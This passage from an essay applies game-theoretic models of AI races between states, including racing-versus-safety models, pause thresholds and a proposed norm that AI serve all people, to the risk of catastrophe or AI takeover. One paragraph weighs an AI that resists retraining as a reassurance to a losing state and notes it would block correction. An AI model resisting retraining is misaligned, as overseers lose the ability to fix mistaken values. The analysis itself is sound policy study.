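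For C = 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, so Ash is right only if the harm of losing control is no greater than the benefit of winning. The threshold falls to 10 per cent for C = 9 and 1 per cent for C = 99. Roussel and colleagues likewise calculate how harmful superintelligence must be before a moratorium is in states' interest.

The essay is right that however bad losing is, it never turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that builds while its rival pauses cannot lose. But this may reassure a government less than it should, because the worse losing is, the more confidence a state needs in its rival before it pauses. With C at 9, r at 20 per cent and losing worth −1, it must think the chance that its rival will pause is above 44 per cent. If losing is worth −3, that chance must be above 62 per cent.

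Whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma also depends on what their decision-makers think r and C are. According to the essay, the company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. A president who thinks the risk is 1 per cent and C is 9 is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much winning is worth

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much a state would gain by winning the race, as well as how much it would risk. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower two of these payoffs.

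They cut the payoff from a joint race to 1 because of several possible catastrophes, including a takeover by AI, misuse by the people who control it and preventive war. These risks rest on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the others. They also cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because being first may not be enough to dominate a rival. An AI that could defeat a rival fifteen steps behind might have no decisive edge over one a single step behind. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, since a follower can copy or steal the leader's models. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which intelligence alone does not produce.

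They accept that AI that rapidly improves itself might still open a large gap between the leader and its rivals. But such rapid improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and it could not then use that AI to dominate anyone.

Under the revised payoffs, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, that is correct, but racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Restraint becomes attractive only if the lone racer's payoff falls below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do say that only the order of the payoffs matters and that some of the risks may be worse than the tables imply.

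Their other argument, which does more to close the gap, is that a state's own choice changes what its rival does, since a government that starts to race persuades the other that it must race too. In 2025 they saw no race under way yet, pointing to modest government spending and the free movement of talent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still finds that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could provoke a race by assuming that China is set on one. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

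### When one side prefers supremacy

All these arguments assume that both states would rather have joint restraint than a joint race. A state that expects to win may not. In the table below, A is the stronger state and B is in the same position as in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Supremacy contest | B adopts the norm | B stays partisan |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the norm | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A stays partisan | 6, 0 | 4, 1 |

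A and B each stay partisan whatever the other does, so A gets 4 and B gets 1. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, A would be worse off under joint adoption, so it would refuse even an agreement that inspectors could check perfectly and B could never break.

In the August 2026 essay's model, a state favoured to win can prefer a joint race to a joint pause if the risk of disaster is low. With C at 9, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning prefers the race unless the chance of losing control is above about 6 per cent. A state with an even chance of winning prefers the pause at any risk above zero.

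Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government wants supremacy or only fears its rival's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which fits either motive. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope in 2024 that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they warn that Beijing and Moscow would see this as a threat.

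American sceptics suspect that China wants an agreement for the wrong reasons. NIPP (2026), a defence policy think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It expects the Communist Party to ensure that China does not follow the rules, and compares this with how Germany treated the Treaty of Versailles. If this is correct, China faces the ordinary temptation of the prisoner's dilemma, to cheat while the other side complies, rather than rejecting a shared outcome altogether. Inspection and penalties might in principle deal with cheating, but not with a leading state that simply prefers to win.

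Such a leader may still agree to joint adoption in return for a concession. In the table, joint adoption leaves A worse off by 1 and B better off by 2, so if B offered A a concession worth between 1 and 2, perhaps on trade, both would gain. B might also make supremacy harder to attain, for instance through the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe. But if A values standing above B for its own sake, B would be unwilling to make any concession that A would accept.

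### What carries over to the loyalties of AI

A state that breaks a universalist norm by secretly making its AI partisan may run no extra risk of losing control of the AI, so it avoids much of the cost c that made the RAND model a trust dilemma. When c is small but above zero, even a modest winner's advantage makes the model a prisoner's dilemma. States would therefore be more tempted to cheat on a universalist norm than on a pause, even if both were equally good for them. If c were zero, the two countries in the model would gain nothing by holding back together, so the benefit of a universalist norm has to come from sparing each population the harm that the other side's partisan AI would do.

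Some of the dangers of a breach remain. A partisan superintelligence would frighten a rival at least as much as a hasty one, so the danger of preventive war remains almost entirely. The danger at home remains too, since an AI that will do anything for the state will presumably do anything for whoever controls the state. Citizens would see this as a harm, but the rulers who make the choice might see it as a benefit.

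Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would give a state decisive power. If they are right, a state that cheats with an AI that serves it alone gains less, and the other states lose less. States then have less temptation to cheat and less need for a norm.

States could reduce the temptation to cheat by tying the joint commitment to safety rules, so that a state that broke either would lose the protection of both.

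### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also watch how much their partners gain, because no world government protects them and a partner may later become an enemy. A state may therefore turn down an agreement that would make it richer if its rival would gain more.

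A simple way to show this is to subtract k times the rival's payoff from a state's own. At k = 0 it ignores the rival. At k = 1 a gain to the rival is as bad as an equal loss at home. Such a government in effect gives foreigners a weight of −k, while asking for an AI that gives them a weight above zero. In the original prisoner's dilemma table, joint adoption is then worth 3 − 3k and staying partisan together is worth 1 − k:

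| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the norm | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both stay partisan | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain from joint adoption | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from cheating on a partner that complies | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

The gain from joint adoption is 2(1 − k), which disappears at k = 1, when neither state can do better unless the other does worse. The temptation to cheat grows well before that point, because a state that cheats benefits from its rival's loss as well as its own gain. The trust dilemma in the earlier table, where joint adoption brought 4 and staying partisan alone brought 3, becomes a prisoner's dilemma once k is above 1/4.

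Grieco's own formula is slightly different. He subtracts k times the gap between the two payoffs, so an agreement that benefits both equally loses none of its value, and he thought states would insist on balanced gains. But the temptation to cheat still grows with k, as does the harm of being cheated. He also expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, which would make a joint commitment harder for Washington and Beijing.

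Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the relative-gains problem is serious mainly when there are only two states, and shrinks as the number grows. Suppose there are three equal states, and each subtracts k times the average payoff of the other two from its own payoff. If two of them make a deal that brings each of them 2 and the third nothing, each partner gains 2 − k. That is still 1 when k = 1, because the deal keeps the partners level with each other and puts both ahead of the third state.

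This offers limited reassurance when two countries lead the field. It also fits poorly with a universalist norm, because if the deal brings the third state 2 as well, each partner's gain falls back to 2 − 2k. States that worry about their relative position therefore have a reason to limit the norm's benefits to the partners' own citizens.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell explained why states might care whether a rival gains more than they do. The states in his model want only to do well themselves, but a rival that gains more today may be able to attack them later. This fear blocks cooperation if war would do little enough damage to the attacker to be worth starting. If war would be too destructive for any state to start, states can cooperate even when their rivals gain more.

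On this view, k depends largely on military technology. It will be low if nuclear deterrence survives and the lead in AI changes hands from year to year, and close to 1 if a superintelligence could disarm a rival. So the people most convinced that AI will decide everything have the most reason to fear their rival's gains. A norm could itself lower k, because an AI that gives real weight to the interests of a rival's people is a poor weapon against them. But this would work only if the AI's owner could not quickly retrain it.

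States can also choose arrangements that keep their relative positions fixed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries merge leading companies into one laboratory and share its models. Software can be copied freely, so both countries could have the models and neither would fall behind. They say the computing power to run the models would also have to be split roughly equally, because a state with 10,000 times fewer copies would hardly be an equal. Each country would get a version adapted to its own values, so the plan would preserve the balance of power even if both versions were wholly partisan. However, the leading country would have to give up its lead. Goldstein and Salib say that states would give up only "a shot at ruling the world" in exchange for peace, but that chance is what a state seeking supremacy wants most.

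### When each rival gains

The earlier example, in which AIs choose between X and Y, can combine balance and rivalry. Picking Y leaves an AI's own people worse off by 1 and the other side's people better off by 7. The weaker state's AI faces this choice f times for each time the stronger state's AI does. If both states adopt AI that weighs everyone's interests, then for each choice the stronger state's AI faces, the stronger state's people gain 7f − 1 and the weaker state's people gain 7 − f.

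If the stronger state subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own, it gains from joint adoption only when f exceeds (1 + 7k)/(7 + k). When k is 0 this threshold is 1/7, as before. When k is 0.5 the weaker state must be at least 60 per cent as active as the stronger, and when k is 1 even equally active states gain nothing. Only the stronger state needs persuading, because the weaker state gains at any k below 1.

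Both states must also be willing to keep the agreement. Between equals, when one state cheats, its own people gain 1 and its rival's people lose 7. If its government values each unit of the rival's loss at k, cheating is worth 1 + 7k to that government. At k = 0.5 this is 4.5, so the penalty needed to deter cheating would be 4.5 times the one needed for a government that places no value on its rival's losses.

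The terms look better if the states agree before they know who will be ahead. Suppose the weaker state will end up a tenth as active as the stronger. With k at 0, joint adoption would lose the stronger state 0.3 and gain the weaker 6.9, so a state should accept unless it is more than about 96 per cent sure of being the stronger. With k at 0.5, it should refuse once it is more than about 65 per cent sure. An American government that expected its lead to last might well be that confident, and would then have little reason to sign unless China offered something more.

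## How the winner's loyalties change the incentive to race

The winner's advantage over the loser, which the models of racing described so far take as given, depends partly on what the winner's AI does after the race. If that AI would also look after the loser, a state has less to fear from losing and less reason to cut safety to win. A universalist norm might therefore make the race itself less dangerous.

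Suppose that only the winner gets to use its AI, which again picks X (3 at home, −5 abroad) if it is partisan and Y (2 in both places) if it is universalist. State A's people then fare as follows:

| What the states would build | If A wins | If B wins | A's stake in winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both partisan AI | 3 | −5 | 8 |
| Only A universalist AI | 2 | −5 | 7 |
| Only B universalist AI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
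| Both universalist AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A's stake depends almost entirely on the AI that B would build, and A's own choice changes it by only 1. Joint adoption removes the stake for both states, whereas a leader that committed alone would reduce its rival's stake much more than its own.

### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such stakes affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

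A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, an older name for the winner's advantage. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the example above, if A regards a disaster as no worse than a victory for B's partisan AI, then A's e is 1 when both AIs are partisan, 1/8 when only B's is universalist, and 0 when both are universalist.

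The value of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 0.5, no team can lead by more than 0.5 in capability, but a team can gain 1 point by dropping all its precautions.

Two teams might know nobody's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If both teams have safety level s, a win is worth s to a team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning rather than losing is worth se. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, a gain of dse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d, an expected loss of d/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e), so halving e doubles the safety level, until it reaches 1.

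If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower has to set its own safety level more than Δ lower. Its expected payoff would then be slightly less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With e at 0.5 it is 0.4, and with e at 0.2 the leader can take every precaution. Because e here is the follower's, a leader can be safer and still win when its rival has less to fear from the leader's AI.

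In between, each team may know its own capability but not its rival's. For two teams and µ = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 73% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by very different amounts. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk never drops below 67 per cent, however small e becomes. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), so the teams' scores bunch together as e falls. A team that took more care would lose to one that was less capable and less careful, so it takes less care to keep the more reckless team from winning, even if it barely minds losing as such.

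When everyone knows all the capabilities, the risk falls to zero as e does, but most of the drop comes only when e is already small. For e no greater than µ, the risk is r − r²/3, where r is e/µ. At µ = 0.5, e would have to fall to about 0.05 to bring the risk down to 10 per cent. A norm that made losing only half as bad would leave the race very dangerous.

More competitors make it harder to eliminate the risk by reducing enmity. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the risk at e = 0.25 is 60 per cent instead of zero, and it disappears only when e falls to 0.1. But if skill matters enough, enmity may do no harm. Two teams without information take every precaution at µ = 2, even when e is 1.

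Armstrong and colleagues list ways to lower enmity, such as building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and "agreeing to common aims". The last comes close to a universalist norm, but they do not work out what the winner's AI would have to do for the loser. Some of the other methods could lower enmity even if every AI stayed partisan.

### Luck and secrecy

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model becomes the earlier one. Once luck matters, both states choose full safety as enmity approaches zero, so they escape the trap that kept the risk at 67 per cent.

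Greater enmity never makes states safer in this model, whatever they know about each other. When m is high, the risk can approach its maximum even at low enmity, so a norm would have to remove most of the winner's advantage to reduce the risk much.

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be rivals, or the technology may give the winner such an advantage that losing is dangerous. They suggest that the United States would have run fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. They also point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on a new fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. A universalist norm addresses the second source by reducing the harm a rival's victory would do to the loser, though the rivalry itself would remain.

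Their model also lets both states run dangerous tests before one of them wins. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, neither knows its capability and m is very high, their formula for µ = 0.5 gives a risk of 87.5 per cent at an enmity of 1, 62.5 per cent at 0.5 and 12.5 per cent at 0.25. When only the winner's choices matter, the risks are lower, at 75, 50 and 0 per cent. A state that may lose has a reason to test carefully only if it expects to benefit from the winner's success, so here its rival's loyalties affect its behaviour even when it is losing.

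Openness about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States tend to compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but they may cut safety drastically to get ahead when they discover they are close. For one set of values (µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), openness makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

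This complicates a universalist norm, because inspectors who examined a rival's AI to learn whose interests it serves might also learn how capable it is. If they found that the two states were nearly tied late in a decisive race, the inspection could increase the risk that the norm was meant to reduce.

### When a pause becomes stable

Teams in these models can adjust their safety by small amounts. In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues instead give two states a choice between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, so its safety level s is 0.85. The 15 per cent figure draws on surveys of AI researchers.

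A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how hostile the states are, how much the winner's gains also benefit the loser, and how fast a win turns into military power. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Armstrong and colleagues used a scale that limited how much worse a catastrophe could be than a rival's victory, but here C can be larger than anything a state could win.

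Whether a state pauses depends on two thresholds. Let P be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and B = (1 − s)/σ. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ W × P × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races when

C ≥ W × P × s × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

These thresholds produce four "strategic worlds":

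- Safe Harmony: C is so high that both states pause.
- Preemption: C is low enough that both states race.
- Trust: the states are in a trust dilemma.
- Subversion: the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

Take two equal states, with σ at 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The extra 32 points are worth 0.32W, and the added danger costs 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C). Pausing is therefore better when 1 + C is at least 2.59W. If the rival races, a state that pauses wins only 18 per cent of the time, and it prevents the danger only in those cases. It then needs 1 + C to be at least 9.86W. Calculated from the paper's formulas, the thresholds are:

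| Winner's advantage (W) | C at which a mutual pause is stable | C at which pausing pays against a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | any | any |

Roussel and colleagues do not discuss whom the winner's AI would serve, so treating a universalist norm as a cut in W is an interpretation of their model. On that reading, the norm could make a pause possible between states that are not especially afraid of losing control. A government that puts C at 1 would race at W = 1 whatever its rival did. At W = 0.7, it would pause if it were confident enough that its rival would too. Cutting W to 0.7 has the same effect on this government as persuading it that C is 1.86. Roussel and colleagues instead put their hopes in rising fear of AI, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans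 thought AI threatened humanity.

The government still needs some confidence that its rival will pause. With C at 1 and W at 0.7, it should pause only if it thinks there is more than an 85 per cent chance that its rival will. With W at 0.4, a 31 per cent chance is enough. A deeper cut in the winner's advantage makes a pause easier to start as well as more stable. W would have to fall to about 0.1 for even a state that put C at zero to pause regardless of what its rival did.

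Other conditions can matter as much as W. If σ doubles to 0.2, a mutual pause between equal states is stable from C = 0.76 even at W = 1, because racing then increases a state's chance of winning by less. Armstrong's and Roussel's models also make simplifications that could change the results. For example, both end the race when one side wins, but a real loser might go on to build its own system.

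### The state that is behind

When one state leads, the follower's stake usually determines whether both can pause. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 3. At W = 1, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because its threshold against a racing rival is 2.95, just below C. But the follower races even if the leader pauses, because its threshold is 3.14, just above C. This is the Subversion case. If the follower's W falls to 0.7, its threshold falls to 1.90 and both states pause, even if the leader's W stays at 1. Since the follower's W depends on what the leader's AI would do, the leader can influence it through the loyalties it gives that AI.

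Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar result about followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the follower is close behind, the follower is willing to gamble on a risky technology to gain an advantage. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the follower no longer needs to gamble. A norm that reduced hostility could also lower that risk, without giving the follower better technology.

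People also behave this way in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their attitudes to risk mattered less. These findings are exploratory, and because the competitive structure stayed the same throughout, the experiment did not test whether people would take more care if losing were less bad for them. The results do suggest that it is sensible to try to reduce the fear of falling behind.

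### Why safer technology may not be enough

Making AI safer to build may not solve these problems. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. States that were holding back from the most dangerous technologies may go ahead once those technologies become safer, which can cancel the improvement or even increase the overall risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which everyone learns of a breakthrough in AI safety, but the systems that companies deploy are just as risky a few years later.

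The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can produce the same effect. Suppose two equal states put C at 2 and W at 1. When racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a mutual pause is stable because C is above the threshold of 1.59. If better methods cut the risk to 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.93 and both states race, which raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5 per cent. If W were 0.7, the threshold at 5 per cent risk would be 1.75 and the pause would survive. States that expect progress in safety therefore have another reason to reduce the winner's advantage.

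A universalist norm could itself cause risk compensation. An AI trained to care about everyone might do less harm if it escaped human control, and a government that believed this would lower its estimate of C. If the norm cut W from 1 to 0.7 but also cut C from 2 to 0.7, two equal states that could previously sustain a pause would race. The overall effect could still be good if a catastrophe would be less harmful, but governments that believed this too readily would take more risk than they realized.

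### Giving nobody a reason to fight

The idea that shared benefits could make a race less intense predates these models. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. One of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's initial values. If every group of programmers built an AI that consulted the same humanity in the same way, it would matter much less which group finished first.

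In the racing model's terms, Yudkowsky was trying to bring e to zero by making it not matter who wins. This is more ambitious than a norm that gives outsiders some weight. If two states each build an AI that favours its own people five to one, each still has a reason to want to win.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed the common good principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a company could start by promising to share any profits above a very high ceiling with everyone. The promise would cost almost nothing when made, because any one company would be very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

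Payments from the winning state could make up for the losing state's lost markets, but they would not protect it from a rival that used AI to coerce it. Yudkowsky's proposal addresses both problems, provided the loser believes that the winner built the AI it promised and expects to like what that AI would do.

### When losing stays costly

The winner might change its AI after the race. During the race it has a reason to honour the norm, because a rival that felt threatened would race harder. Once it has won, that reason disappears, and the loser may be unable to punish a breach. A government deciding whether to race therefore has to estimate the chance, t, that a victorious rival would retrain its universalist AI to be partisan. If losing to a universalist AI gives a W of 0.2 and losing to a partisan one gives a W of 1, the government's W is 0.2 + 0.8t.

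If the states are equal, σ is 0.1 and C is 1, a government that gives its rival an even chance of pausing will itself pause only if its W is below about 0.51, which requires it to put t below 39 per cent. The norm can therefore do some good even if governments don't completely trust the winner, but a government that thinks retraining is more likely than not would still race.

An AI that resisted retraining would reassure the loser. But if its values were mistaken, the winner could not correct them, which is much of what people mean by losing control. States could therefore reduce W by raising C. A safer arrangement might allow retraining only if both states agreed, although the loser would then need some way to stop the winner from retraining the AI alone.

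The loser may also reject the values that the winner's AI serves. W measures how bad losing looks to the government that decides whether to race, whatever the AI's designers believe they are offering. Suppose a universalist AI gives a foreign population better medicine, higher incomes and uncensored news because it thinks these are in their interest. The people might welcome all three, but their rulers could see the news as a threat to their hold on power and put W close to 1. A democratic government might react the same way to an AI that gave its citizens prosperity but no vote on how the AI was run. Lowering W therefore requires some agreement on whose interests count and what those interests are.

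Even an AI that the loser trusts and likes may not be enough if the states care about relative gains. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0.8 and a disaster leaves both with 0. For a state that cares only about its own people, e is 0.2. If the state subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own, winning is worth 0.6 and losing 0.3, so e rises to 0.5. In the racing model with µ = 0.5 and full information, this raises the chance of disaster from 35 to 67 per cent. If the state subtracts all of its rival's gain, winning is worth 0.2 and losing −0.2, so it would prefer disaster to losing. The norm could change that preference only by leaving the loser exactly as well off as the winner.

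## Why a state is unlikely to adopt the norm alone

When a government decides what its AI will value, it chooses the aims of an agent that will deal with other states for it, which economists call strategic delegation. An agent whose aims differ from its owner's can sometimes serve the owner better than one that shares them, because rivals adjust to what they expect the agent to do. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can gain by binding themselves in this way. If a government could gain from an AI less partisan than itself, it might adopt a universalist norm without waiting for its rival.

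### Managers with aims of their own

In the 1980s the economist John Vickers and others applied Schelling's idea to companies. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two companies whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first decides how much to reward a manager for profit and how much for sales. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then compete.

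When the companies compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner gains by rewarding sales. The manager then produces more than a profit-seeker would, and the rival's manager responds by cutting back. But the other owner can do the same. Suppose both companies have the same costs and each earns 400 when both managers pursue profit alone. If an owner can choose only between that and the mixture of aims that both owners choose in equilibrium, the paper's formulas give these profits, with A's first:

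| Quantity competition | B's manager pursues profit | B's manager also pursues sales |
|---|---|---|
| A's manager pursues profit | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| A's manager also pursues sales | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both owners end up with aggressive managers and lower profits. An owner does better with a restrained manager, however, when the companies compete on price and sell similar but not identical products. If one manager keeps prices high, the other can raise prices too, and both companies earn more than they would with managers who pursued profit alone. So a more restrained agent can benefit the side that appoints it, but only if the other side responds with restraint.

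### The dilemma one level up

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can also describe how two finished AIs treat each other. Suppose each AI either cooperates with the other side or exploits it, and each knows the other's aims.

Suppose an AI gives outsiders a weight of w. If the other AI cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to the first AI and exploiting is worth 5, so the first AI cooperates when w is above 2/3. If the other AI exploits, cooperating is worth 5w and exploiting is worth 1 + w, so the first AI cooperates when w is above 1/4. An AI with a w below 1/4 therefore always exploits, as a wholly partisan one would, and an AI with a w above 2/3 always cooperates. An AI with a w between 1/4 and 2/3 exploits a rival that cooperates and cooperates with a rival that exploits.

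A government choosing among three designs would expect these payoffs for its own people:

| Its own AI | Rival's AI has w = 0 | Rival's AI has w = 0.5 | Rival's AI has w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| w = 0.5 | 0 | about 2.6 | 5 |
| w = 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two universalist AIs escape the prisoner's dilemma, but if only one state adopts the norm, the original payoffs still apply, with 0 for the adopter and 5 for its rival. The governments therefore face the same dilemma when deciding whether to adopt it. A partisan AI exploits the other side whatever it expects that side to do, so one state's restraint would not lead it to cooperate.

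A weight of 0.5 on both sides turns the AIs' dealings into a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. In the two most stable outcomes, one AI exploits and the other cooperates, so one state gets 5 and the other 0 even though the AIs are identical. If nothing settles which AI exploits, each cooperates with a probability of 2/3. Each state then gets about 2.6 on average, with a 1 in 9 chance that both AIs exploit.

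That is much better than 1 each, so both states gain if each uses an AI with w = 0.5. But the arrangement isn't stable, because either government could get 5 by replacing its AI with a partisan one. A state that adopts w = 0.5 alone is also no safer than one that adopts w = 1, since either AI gets 0 against a partisan rival.

### Whether restraint invites restraint

In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival's best action is the same whatever the other state does. In many real dealings it can change, so the effect of one state's restraint depends on how the rival's incentives shift in response. Economists call two parties' actions strategic complements if more of an action by one makes more of it worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes less worthwhile.

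Research on the evolution of preferences uses the same distinction to ask when people who care about others can survive among the selfish. In these models, preferences guide behaviour and material success determines which preferences spread. The calculation closely resembles that of an owner choosing a manager's aims. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that whether altruism survives depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

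*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes a model in which two parties choose efforts x and y, and the first party's payoff is (b − x)x + cxy. When c is positive, each party's effort makes the other's more productive. The stable preference puts a weight of 1 − c/2 on one's own payoff and c/2 on the other's. The ratio of the second weight to the first, w, is therefore c/(2 − c), or 1/3 when c = 0.5.

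With b = 30 and c = 0.5, two selfish parties get 400 each, and two parties that each give the other's payoff a weight of w = 1/3 get about 422 each. If only one party has w = 1/3, it gets about 402 and its selfish partner gets about 418. The altruistic party gains because the selfish one responds to its extra effort by working harder too. A state could therefore sometimes benefit from going first, even if it cared only about its own people.

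But the gain is small, and the rival gains eleven times as much. A government that subtracted even a tenth of its rival's gain from its own would refuse. When c is negative, one party's effort reduces the return on the other's, and the stable w is also negative. At c = −0.5, the stable w is −0.2, so the government does best with an AI that counts foreigners' gains as losses.

States that compete over AI probably face both kinds of situation. Sharing warnings about new diseases or software flaws may resemble the case with a positive c, since each side's data makes the other's more useful. Competition for customers or disputed waters looks more like the opposite case, because when one side holds back, the other can take more. A self-interested government might therefore want an AI that is generous in some matters and aggressive in others, rather than one that follows a general norm.

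### When nobody can see an AI's aims

A generous disposition can only change a rival's behaviour if the rival knows about it. Alger and Weibull report that evolution favours pure self-interest when preferences are private and people meet at random in a large population, because hidden generosity leaves the generous person worse off without changing how others act. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that stable outcomes must be efficient if everyone can see everyone else's preferences, but must be Nash equilibria if nobody can. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

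Two states resemble two separate populations more than a single mixed one. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that, in this case, even a slight chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can destabilise mutual exploitation. This offers only limited hope, because when preferences are almost hidden, no other fixed pattern of behaviour is stable either.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, apply this approach to AI. In their model, people meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each first picks an AI to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate but can't tell who else is like them.

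In an illustration with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, conditional cooperators gain an extra 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. If people can choose a moral AI that everyone recognises, selfish people never do, but some conditional cooperators do once their share of the population is above 1/6, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate in return.

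When conditional cooperators are 40 per cent of the population, 70 per cent of them use the moral AI. The selfish then earn 2.1 on average, while the conditional cooperators earn 1.3. Because the selfish earn more, they spread, the share of conditional cooperators falls towards 1/6, and nobody uses the moral AI any more.

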